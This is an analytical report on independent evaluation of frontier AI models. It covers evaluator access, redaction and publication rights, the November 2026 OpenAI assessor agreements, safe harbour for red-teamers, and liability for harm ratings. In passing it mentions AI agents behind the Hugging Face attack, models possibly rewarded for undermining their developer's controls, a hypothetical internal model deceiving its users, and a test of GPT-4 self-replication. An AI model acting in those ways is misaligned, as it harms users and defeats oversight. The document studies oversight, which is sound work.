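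If a developer accepts only "dangerous" or "not dangerous" as findings, it has a reason to limit evaluators' access, because weaker tests find fewer problems. This is a strong argument for letting verifiers report "insufficient evidence", as Kalkar and colleagues want. But that finding achieves nothing if the developer can release the model anyway and write in the system card that outsiders "found no evidence of danger". A simple rule would bar developers from citing an inconclusive evaluation as support for a release.

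The evaluator should also explain what was missing. An evaluator who writes "We couldn't tell, because we never saw the model without its filters" gives the developer something to fix and lets readers judge whether the gap was the developer's fault.

### Six days at OpenAI

The review of the Hugging Face attack shows how little time outsiders can get, even after a serious incident. OpenAI let three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research study what its agents had done. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the parties first planned two days on site, but the work took six days over three visits. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

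Three people reading transcripts for eight hours a day, at two minutes each, would get through 4,320 in six days and have no time for anything else. In practice, the researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

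*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the researchers couldn't question the model or examine the infrastructure data directly. They could report what the agents had done in the transcripts they examined, but it would be hard to estimate how likely the agents were to do it again without running the model under slightly different conditions.

OpenAI removed non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually received, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that some of their decisions about the text reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

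### Why developers want confidentiality

Developers have some good reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. Evaluators with grey-box access can work out details of a model's design that competitors would like to know, and a report on a filter's weak points could help attackers. An evaluator who works with several companies might also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

Charnock and colleagues think that leaks are unlikely and that developers can manage the risk with methods common in other industries. For example, evaluators can use temporary accounts, read documents in a supervised room, and run tests on the developer's own servers. Embedded evaluators will come across more secrets by accident, but the developer has more control over people in its own building than over files on outside computers.

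According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and stopping evaluators from working at two developers at once. The second measure would worsen the shortage of qualified people. It would also mean that fewer evaluators have seen inside two companies and can notice when one lacks a safeguard the other considers essential.

Some information is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. If a developer trained a model on a large collection of unpublished laboratory records, a competitor would want to know, and so would anyone judging how much the model could help a poisoner. A person with knowledge of earlier evaluations told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

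Developers may also fear that an evaluator will find something embarrassing or illegal. This fear is understandable but is a much weaker reason for secrecy, because the public has an interest in the findings the company would want to hide. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle publication and legal demands for documents.

### Who controls the report

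In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

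The account comes from anonymous sources, and Anthropic and OpenAI dispute parts of it. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether the redactions were major.

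A company that can only redact a report may remove the evidence for a conclusion, but the conclusion still appears, and readers can see that something is missing. A right of approval lets the company stop the whole report. Anthropic wants this right over newcomers because they don't yet know how its models operate. That would justify a right to comment and correct errors, but it doesn't seem to justify a veto.

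An approval right also binds the evaluators least able to refuse it. METR can turn down bad terms, but a university group doing its first evaluation probably can't.

One compromise is to write a private report and a public one. For its audit of four companies in early 2026, METR prepared a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. Each company at least saw METR's full criticism of that company's practices, even if the public did not see all of it.

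### The agreements of November 2026

The four groups that OpenAI invited in November 2026 have quite different terms. The table draws on Transluce's announcement, press reports, and statements by OpenAI and Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Work agreed | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, and staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports, with limits on evidence and on what staff say |
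| METR | Two assessments, one agreed only in outline | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report, but with no results for internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

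In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards. METR will look for misbehaviour in that training run that OpenAI's own tests missed. Goodfire's work probably comes closest to AL3. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Goodfire is now examining the internals of OpenAI's models, but more to help the company's researchers than to judge their work.

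Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has promised not to withhold or redact it because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule about conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning from the monitoring system, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Readers can then tell that something may be wrong, but they have little idea what it is.

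Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions. It can ask for more access as it works, and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

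The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings, which partly makes up for the most worrying restriction in the agreement. Transluce can't publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though embedding was largely meant to give outside researchers access to these models. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its users, it could tell the committee but not the public.

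Anthropic's terms are harder to compare, because the company has announced fewer details. METR seems to have better terms there than at OpenAI, with control over what it publishes and, for six people, access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report in November suggests that this control is real. In September, Anthropic said it was still working out what Faculty, Accenture's AI business, could see and how it would report. Faculty might count as a new evaluator whose reports need approval.

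### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics say OpenAI has broken Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

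Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine also objects that OpenAI can give each assessor different terms.

OpenAI replies that there are still no standards for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

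The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. But evaluators don't always need to see everything. One of the four claims Apollo will check is that OpenAI's training did not reward models for undermining the company's controls. The right training records might be enough to test that claim, even without access to Slack.

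Narrow access is a bigger problem when the danger is unknown. An evaluator who checks four claims can confirm all four and never learn about another problem that all the company's engineers know about. The pilots could therefore support judgements about specific claims, but not an overall rating of how dangerous OpenAI's models are.

Mowshowitz similarly thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work but fell short of what Altman had pledged. OpenAI describes the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which are less demanding than Altman's pledge.

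The dispute sharpened in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. NPR gives no reason for the dismissals, so its report is not evidence that OpenAI fired anyone for helping outsiders. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI presents the November agreements as a first phase and says it expects to go further.

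Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make the assessors' work harder. The assessors depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out, and employees who have just seen a colleague in that role lose his job may be more careful about what they say.

In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms than any of the November pilots is known to have. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give reasons for refusing a request. Assessment would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. If the company failed to deal with a serious concern, evaluators could eventually take it to a government body. This last step would matter most for a finding like the deceptive internal model, which currently can be taken no further than OpenAI's own committee.

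### "Independence by permission"

Social media researchers have tried a similar arrangement with stronger publication rights. In 2020, Meta invited two academics to lead a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected the American presidential election, and they recruited 15 others. The academics took no money from Meta and registered their plans in advance. They had the final say over the papers, and Meta could object only on grounds such as privacy or the law. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

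Michael Wagner, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (*Science*, 2023), he judged that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for future work between companies and academics. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew what data existed, while the academics could request any data they knew about.

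A later dispute shows how much this can matter. One of the experiments compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues reported that emergency changes Meta made to the usual feed around the election had reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in it. The experiment may therefore have made the usual feed look better than it normally was. Meta hadn't kept the changes secret, and newspapers had written about them at the time, but the paper's readers could easily have missed their significance.

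Unlike Apollo and Transluce, the academics could publish whatever they found, but the company still influenced what they could find. AI evaluators face the same problem if a developer chooses which models, transcripts and staff they see. Evaluators should at least ask how the developer chose them, and check some material they have picked at random.

Permission to study a model could come from a regulator instead of the company. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data from the largest online platforms. If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide the data unless it can justify an exception. A similar law for AI models would let a university group propose a question the developer would not have chosen.

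### Testing without an invitation

The terms of use that uninvited researchers accept may forbid much of what red-teaming involves, and the developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Gary Marcus and Reid Southen describe how Midjourney banned Southen while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce images from films.

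*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for that research (a technical safe harbour). The technical safe harbour may matter more in practice, because an account suspension takes seconds and can end a project, while lawsuits against researchers are rare.

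Developers can reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that developers could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. Vetting is safer for the developer but favours people at well-known institutions. An appeal would also protect people outside academia, such as Southen, who worked as a film artist.

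A developer's promise to protect researchers has to cover research on a model's harmful answers. In 2024, several developers protected conventional security research, such as looking for ways into other people's accounts, but didn't clearly extend this protection to that work. A biologist testing whether a chatbot would help someone poison people could have had less protection than a hacker who found a flaw in the login page.

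Safe harbour usually requires researchers to report problems privately and give the developer time to fix them before publishing. This is sensible when publication would help attackers. But the rules need a time limit, because otherwise a developer could block publication by extending the wait indefinitely.

A safe harbour doesn't give researchers any access that customers lack, so they can rarely say how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. They can, however, test the released product as a criminal would find it. If an embedded team finds that a model gives sound advice on 40 tasks without safeguards, and an uninvited researcher finds that the public version still does so on 15, the biology group can judge the safeguards much better than it could from either finding alone.

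Invited evaluators also need some protection. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September 2026 asking for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies, and protection from retaliation. For an evaluator that mainly fears not being invited back, a contract guaranteeing access to the developer's next two models, whatever it reports about the current one, would help more than a promise not to sue, which would do little to address that fear.

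## Responsibility for a rating, and the option of refusing

A good contract can protect the university biology group's access, but the group still has to face the consequences of the score it gives. Suppose it gives a model 2 out of 10 for potential damage, assuming that the developer's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and that customers can't train the model further. The developer writes in its system card that external experts rated the model 2 out of 10, and releases it. Six months later, somebody uses the model to poison 40 people.

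Whether the group shares the blame depends on what went wrong. The group is responsible for the accuracy of its score, given the evidence it had, and the developer for the decision to release the model. Both are responsible for foreseeable uses of the score, because the developer chooses how to quote it, but the group can often anticipate that choice and try to prevent a misleading quotation.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
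| --- | --- |
| The group missed dangerous answers that most virologists would have spotted | The group, for an inaccurate score |
| After the group finished, the developer began to let customers train the model, and the poisoner did so | The developer, for relying on a score whose assumptions no longer held |
| The developer had always planned to allow this, and the group knew but said nothing | Both, for a use of the score that they could foresee |
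| The score was right, and the poisoner was lucky | The developer, for accepting the risk, perhaps with good reason |

After a disaster, it is easy to forget that the rating may have been correct. If 100 models each have a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe every year, we should expect about one catastrophe in ten years even if every estimate is correct. Investigators should therefore judge whether a score was careless by what the group knew when it gave the score, whether or not anyone was hurt.

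### Many hands

A real release involves many more people than this. Testers run the tasks, the biology group scores the results, the developer's staff combine the score with their own findings, and executives approve the release. After the poisoning, the testers can point out that they only recorded answers. The biology group can point to its assumptions, the staff to the group's score, and the executives to the staff's advice.

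The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about government officials, whose policies pass through so many offices that it is hard to tell who is responsible for the outcome. He wanted to judge individuals by what they contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they could have acted differently. He rejected the views that only the person at the top should answer for the outcome and that the organisation should answer as a whole.

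On this view, responsibility isn't divided among contributors. If five people contributed to the release, it doesn't follow that each is 20% responsible. The group may be fully responsible for a careless score, and the executives fully responsible for releasing the model on the basis of four days of testing. Hiring outside experts doesn't reduce the executives' responsibility, especially if the executives chose the experts and decided how much they could see.

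These questions are much easier to settle before the work begins. The contract could name one person responsible for the score, another for every public statement about it, and a third for the release, so that none of them could claim to have thought somebody else was checking.

### OpenAI's notice about its red-teamers

OpenAI tried to separate testing from approval when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It had engaged more than 50 experts in areas such as chemistry, cybersecurity and education. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists 41 testers by name, with a notice that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAIs policies".

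This is a useful precedent because it lets a scientist help find faults in a model without seeming to support its release. But the notice covers only the release and the company's policies. In the same passage, OpenAI thanks the testers for informing its risk assessments, and a reader can't tell whether any of the 41 disagreed with those assessments. The notice also appears in the acknowledgements, nearly 30 pages after OpenAI first mentions the experts, so many readers will see the mention but not the notice.

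The system card also contains a small example of the problem of many hands. OpenAI writes that it "facilitated" an early test in which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, assessed whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help. It reports this test "with the conclusion that the current model is probably not yet capable" of doing so. The wording doesn't make clear whether the non-profit, OpenAI or both reached that conclusion, so each could have blamed the other if it had turned out to be wrong.

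Readers can learn more about how far to trust the results from OpenAI's description of the testers' limits than from the notice. OpenAI acknowledged that most testers had advanced education or industry experience and ties to Western, English-speaking countries, and that its choice of testers had probably influenced how they interpreted some risks.

A similar notice would do much less to limit responsibility for a harm score. A red-teamer can report a fault without expressing a view on whether the model is safe enough, but a group that gives a model 2 out of 10 has said that it expects little damage, even if it adds that the score is not an endorsement.

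### Two audits of hiring software

Two disputes from 2021 over software for choosing between job applicants show how a developer can benefit from an outside assessment that covers only part of what the public cares about.

Pymetrics sold computer games that employers used to screen applicants. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited the software and published the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). One of their main questions was whether pymetrics followed the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline for spotting discrimination. Under this rule, every group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women should. The auditors examined the company's code and data, and found that the software did what pymetrics claimed.

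Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the researchers negotiated terms meant to protect their right to publish whatever they found. Critics were still uneasy about the payment and that pymetrics employees had co-written the paper. They also objected that the audit did not set out to establish whether the games picked out people who would be good at the job. The four-fifths rule does not test this, since software that chose applicants at random would usually satisfy it too.

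This criticism does not show that the audit was inaccurate. The problem is that "university researchers have audited our software" sounds like a broader claim than the one the researchers were responsible for, which was that the software keeps to the four-fifths rule. They could also foresee that a company selling hiring software would use the broader claim.

HireVue, which sells video interviews and other assessments, hired a consultancy run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil to conduct an audit. In a January 2021 announcement, the company cited the audit as support for the fairness of its products and said it was dropping its analysis of applicants' faces. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, objected that HireVue had made the audit sound broader than it was. The auditors had looked at only one kind of ready-made assessment, mostly by reading documents and interviewing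 people.

The auditors could not control the announcement. Most people read only the press release, so a statement of limits inside the report has little effect on them. The biology group could ask for a clause that requires the developer to include an agreed sentence stating the score's assumptions whenever it quotes the score, and that lets the group publicly correct misleading statements. If the developer refuses, that is some evidence of how it intends to use the score.

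### What professional codes require

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists who learn that someone is misusing or misrepresenting their work to take reasonable steps to correct it. A psychologist who rated a chatbot for a developer would therefore have a duty to object if the developer misquoted the rating. "Reasonable steps" might mean writing to the company first, then making a public statement if the company doesn't correct the misquotation.

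Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, members should evaluate computer systems thoroughly, including their risks, and work only in areas where they are competent. A computer scientist who estimated how many people might try to start an outbreak, or a virologist who vouched for the developer's filters, would have trouble satisfying the second rule.

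These codes have little force for most AI evaluators, because the association can expel a member but nobody needs to be a member to test a model. A group of evaluators may also include a doctor, a biologist and a programmer who answer to different professional bodies or to none. The codes are probably most useful in negotiations, because it is easier to refuse a powerful client by citing a professional rule than by stating a personal preference.

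### Legal exposure

An evaluator may also worry that victims will sue. If a developer pays $500,000 for an evaluation, and the evaluator estimates a one in 10,000 chance of having to pay $10 billion after a catastrophe, the expected cost is $1 million, twice the fee. A $10 billion judgment would also bankrupt almost any evaluator. Careful groups would therefore decline the work, which might leave it to groups with little to lose.

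*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft released in the US House of Representatives in June, would remove nearly all of this exposure. If a government-licensed verification organisation audited a model that later contributed to a catastrophe, victims could sue the organisation only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An organisation that followed the rules could not, as a matter of law, be guilty of wilful misconduct. Victims could not sue the organisation for financial losses, even if a hospital chain lost $2 billion in a cyberattack.

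The draft takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects people who make and distribute emergency vaccines and treatments. In one place it refers to a "covered countermeasure" that someone gave to the victim, which makes no sense for an AI audit. But the comparison is reasonable, because in both cases lawmakers fear that nobody will do necessary work if one mistake could ruin them.

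The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed in the House in July, keeps the immunity. It covers only catastrophic risks, and the bill's threshold for these is much the same as in the California and New York laws. The poisoning in the example hurt 40 people, and the threshold is more than 50, so the immunity would probably not apply. The immunity also would not protect a university group that tested a model privately for its developer without a licence, even though such groups have the least money for lawyers.

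Legal immunity can also affect the scores evaluators give. If victims can sue an evaluator for underrating a harm, but nobody can sue for overrating one, the evaluator has a reason to give high scores. Immunity removes that reason, while evaluators who want more work from the developer still have a reason to give low scores. Instead of full liability or full immunity, lawmakers could make evaluators liable for careless work up to a fixed amount that they could insure against.

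The main sanction for evaluators in both texts is the loss of their licence. Under the June draft, an organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of protection against catastrophe, even if the organisation had warned the developer. The July bill would let the organisation keep its licence if it identified the weakness, recommended adequate corrections, and can show that the failure came from the developer's refusal to make them.

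This exception is a clear improvement because it separates responsibility for accuracy from responsibility for the release. It also rewards specific warnings. An organisation could easily show that it had identified the weakness if it had written "the filter misses requests in Portuguese", but would struggle if it had written only "biological risks need further attention".

To keep responsibility from being lost among many contributors, both texts would require the organisation's lead assessor to sign a statement certifying that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing important, and that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. If the organisation later decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the government, so its responsibility for foreseeable use would continue after the report was finished. Under the July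 bill, the organisation would also remain fully responsible for any part of the assessment that it gave to a subcontractor.

This last rule matters for universities, which are more likely to be subcontractors than to run a whole assessment. A biology group hired as a subcontractor would have to meet the same duties as the licensed organisation, including the rules on conflicts of interest. It is less clear whether the group would share the organisation's immunity, because the bill has subcontractors "stand in the place of" the organisation but grants immunity only to licensed organisations. A university's lawyers would want this settled before the group started work on a model.

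### If outsiders decline

The usual argument for accepting a developer's request goes like this:

1. If the biology group declines, the developer will rate the model itself.
2. The developer's rating will be worse than the group's.
3. So the group should accept.

If outside researchers refuse, the developer would plausibly rate its own model, since Google DeepMind's staff rate severity even when outsiders do the testing. But the developer could also find another outside group. If careful groups decline because the terms are bad, their replacement may be less careful, which would be a stronger reason to accept than the prospect of the developer rating its own model. However, Thompson was wary of the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing, because anyone involved in a bad decision can use it.

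The developer might also publish nothing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It covers how developers and outsiders report on matters such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of workers who label data. The 2026 update includes 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. The researchers scored each for detail from 0 to 3, where 0 is no reported evaluation, 1 is a vague mention, 2 is concrete results, and 3 is enough detail to understand how the evaluation worked.

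Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Only about 8% of the developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Some developers had also become less open. Meta reported in detail on bias for several early models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

When outside researchers decline to rate a model, the public may get no assessment at all, not even a biased one. One of ten people interviewed from organisations that build models said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies don't talk about their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad.

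The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably exaggerates the difference between developers and outsiders. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies largely by searching for evaluations of these impacts, so an outsider who evaluated nothing would rarely appear in the sample, whereas a developer that evaluated nothing scored 0. Some members of the coalition behind the study had also worked on the models or evaluations it covers, although the researchers applied the same procedure to everything.

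A more basic limit is that the study measured how much people reported, not whether they were right, so a detailed evaluation with a bad method could score 3. The study also left out developers' joint work with METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, because that work deals mostly with other risks, such as biological weapons. It therefore supports the claim that outsiders tell the public more about social impacts, but gives no direct evidence that they would produce better harm scores.

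Outside researchers can't do better on some subjects because only the developer has the information, such as what it paid the people who labelled its data or how much computing it used. This is one reason outside studies of labour conditions hardly exist. The developer is also the only one who knows some of the facts behind a harm score, such as how often the filters fail in daily use.

The study also suggests that outside researchers can be useful without a developer's invitation. Most of the outside work it covers is published studies and public rankings that needed no invitation and gave no overall rating of harm. If the biology group declines to score a model, it can still test the public version and publish what it finds. This works less well for obscure models, because outsiders concentrate on popular systems, mostly American and Chinese. A group that turns down a small developer may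 leave that developer's model without any outside testing.

### When a better rating does more damage

Even if the group's rating would be more accurate than the developer's, it might not reduce harm, because people would also trust it more. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of Americans said they would entrust the design of AI guardrails to independent experts. The survey came from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, but the result is plausible.

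Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model gives dangerously wrong advice about drug doses, and a hospital wants to use it. The developer's assessment would miss the problem 70% of the time, and an assessment by a group of university experts would miss it 40% of the time. The hospital distrusts the developer, so if the rating comes from the developer, the hospital runs its own checks, which catch half of the problems the assessment missed. If the rating comes from the university experts, the hospital skips those checks.

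chance of harm with the developer's rating = 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 7%

chance of harm with the group's rating = 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%

The group is much better at finding the problem, yet patients are slightly less safe. Patients would instead be safer if the group missed the problem only 30% of the time, since the chance of harm would then be 6%, or if the hospital kept running its own checks, which would bring the chance down to 4%. An outside rating therefore has to either be good enough to make up for the caution it replaces or come with a clear statement of what the reader still needs to check.

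A group that has four days with a model and can't publish its assumptions might rate the model's potential harms better than the developer would have alone, and still leave the public worse off. This is a serious objection to agreeing to do a rating on poor terms.

### Four answers to a request

A university group that receives a request for a harm score has at least four possible answers. All of them cost something.

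| Answer | Cost to the group | Cost to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | Loses early access and the chance to influence the release | The developer may rate the model alone, ask a laxer group, or publish nothing |
| Report findings only | Has little say in how the developer interprets them | Readers may not learn what the experts think the results mean |
| Give a conditional rating with published assumptions | More work, in fields it may not know, and a greater risk of misquotation | Readers may remember the number and forget the conditions |
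| Rate for a public body instead | Duties, delay and possibly legal risk | The public has to wait for a body with the power and money to ask |

Researchers should refuse to give a rating when the terms would make any rating misleading, for example when the developer wants a single number and won't allow the assumptions to appear beside it. A silent refusal achieves little, because nobody outside the company learns of it. Developers often want a confidentiality agreement before they reveal project details, so researchers should ask at that stage for the right to say that they were approached and declined, and why. They should have the same right if they withdraw partway through because their access turns out to be too limited.

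Refusing can also leave people at risk. If the group would have found a dangerous fault before the release, the developer or a criminal may instead find it afterwards, and the people whom the fault harms are no better off because the group avoided responsibility for the rating.

If the group reports only findings, it doesn't have to guess how many poisoners there are. But the developer then decides what the findings mean, and if the model gave sound advice on 40 of 50 tasks, the developer may stress the ten failures. If one member of the group thinks that an answer from the model would remove the hardest step in making a poison, the group should still include that warning in the report, even though it goes beyond counting successes.

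Readers learn more from a conditional rating. The group could write: "Grade 2 if filters block at least 99% of dangerous requests and customers cannot train the model; Grade 4 if either condition fails." The developer would find it harder to quote the 2 after changing the filters, because the report already includes the grade for that case. But the group would need people who know about crime and enforcement as well as biology, so the work might take two months instead of two weeks. The group would also need the right to see, before publication, how the developer quotes the grade, and the grade would need an expiry date.

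A grade with two conditions can still appear in a newspaper as just "experts gave it a 2." The group should therefore agree to give a conditional grade only if it is prepared to correct the record in public, and if redactions can't remove the assumptions while leaving the number. Researchers who don't want to dispute a company's public statements would do better to report their findings without a grade.

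Researchers who rate a model for a public body instead don't have to consider the developer's wishes. Under the July bill, the verification organisation would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide a bad result. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days, but the public couldn't use freedom of information law to obtain the redacted parts.

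No federal law of this kind exists yet. The bill's assessments would cover only developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so a university would still have to decide how to respond to all other developers.

The public body's question may also be harder to answer than the developer's. The July bill defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of both. To judge this, the lead organisation would have to estimate the value of better medicine and cheaper software as well as the chance of an outbreak. Biologists have no special ability to do this. As a subcontractor, the biology group could supply the laboratory findings and leave the organisation that signs the report to weigh the benefits.

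The group can also combine these answers. It might give the developer its findings now, offer a conditional grade for the one use it understands well, and refuse to score the model as a whole.
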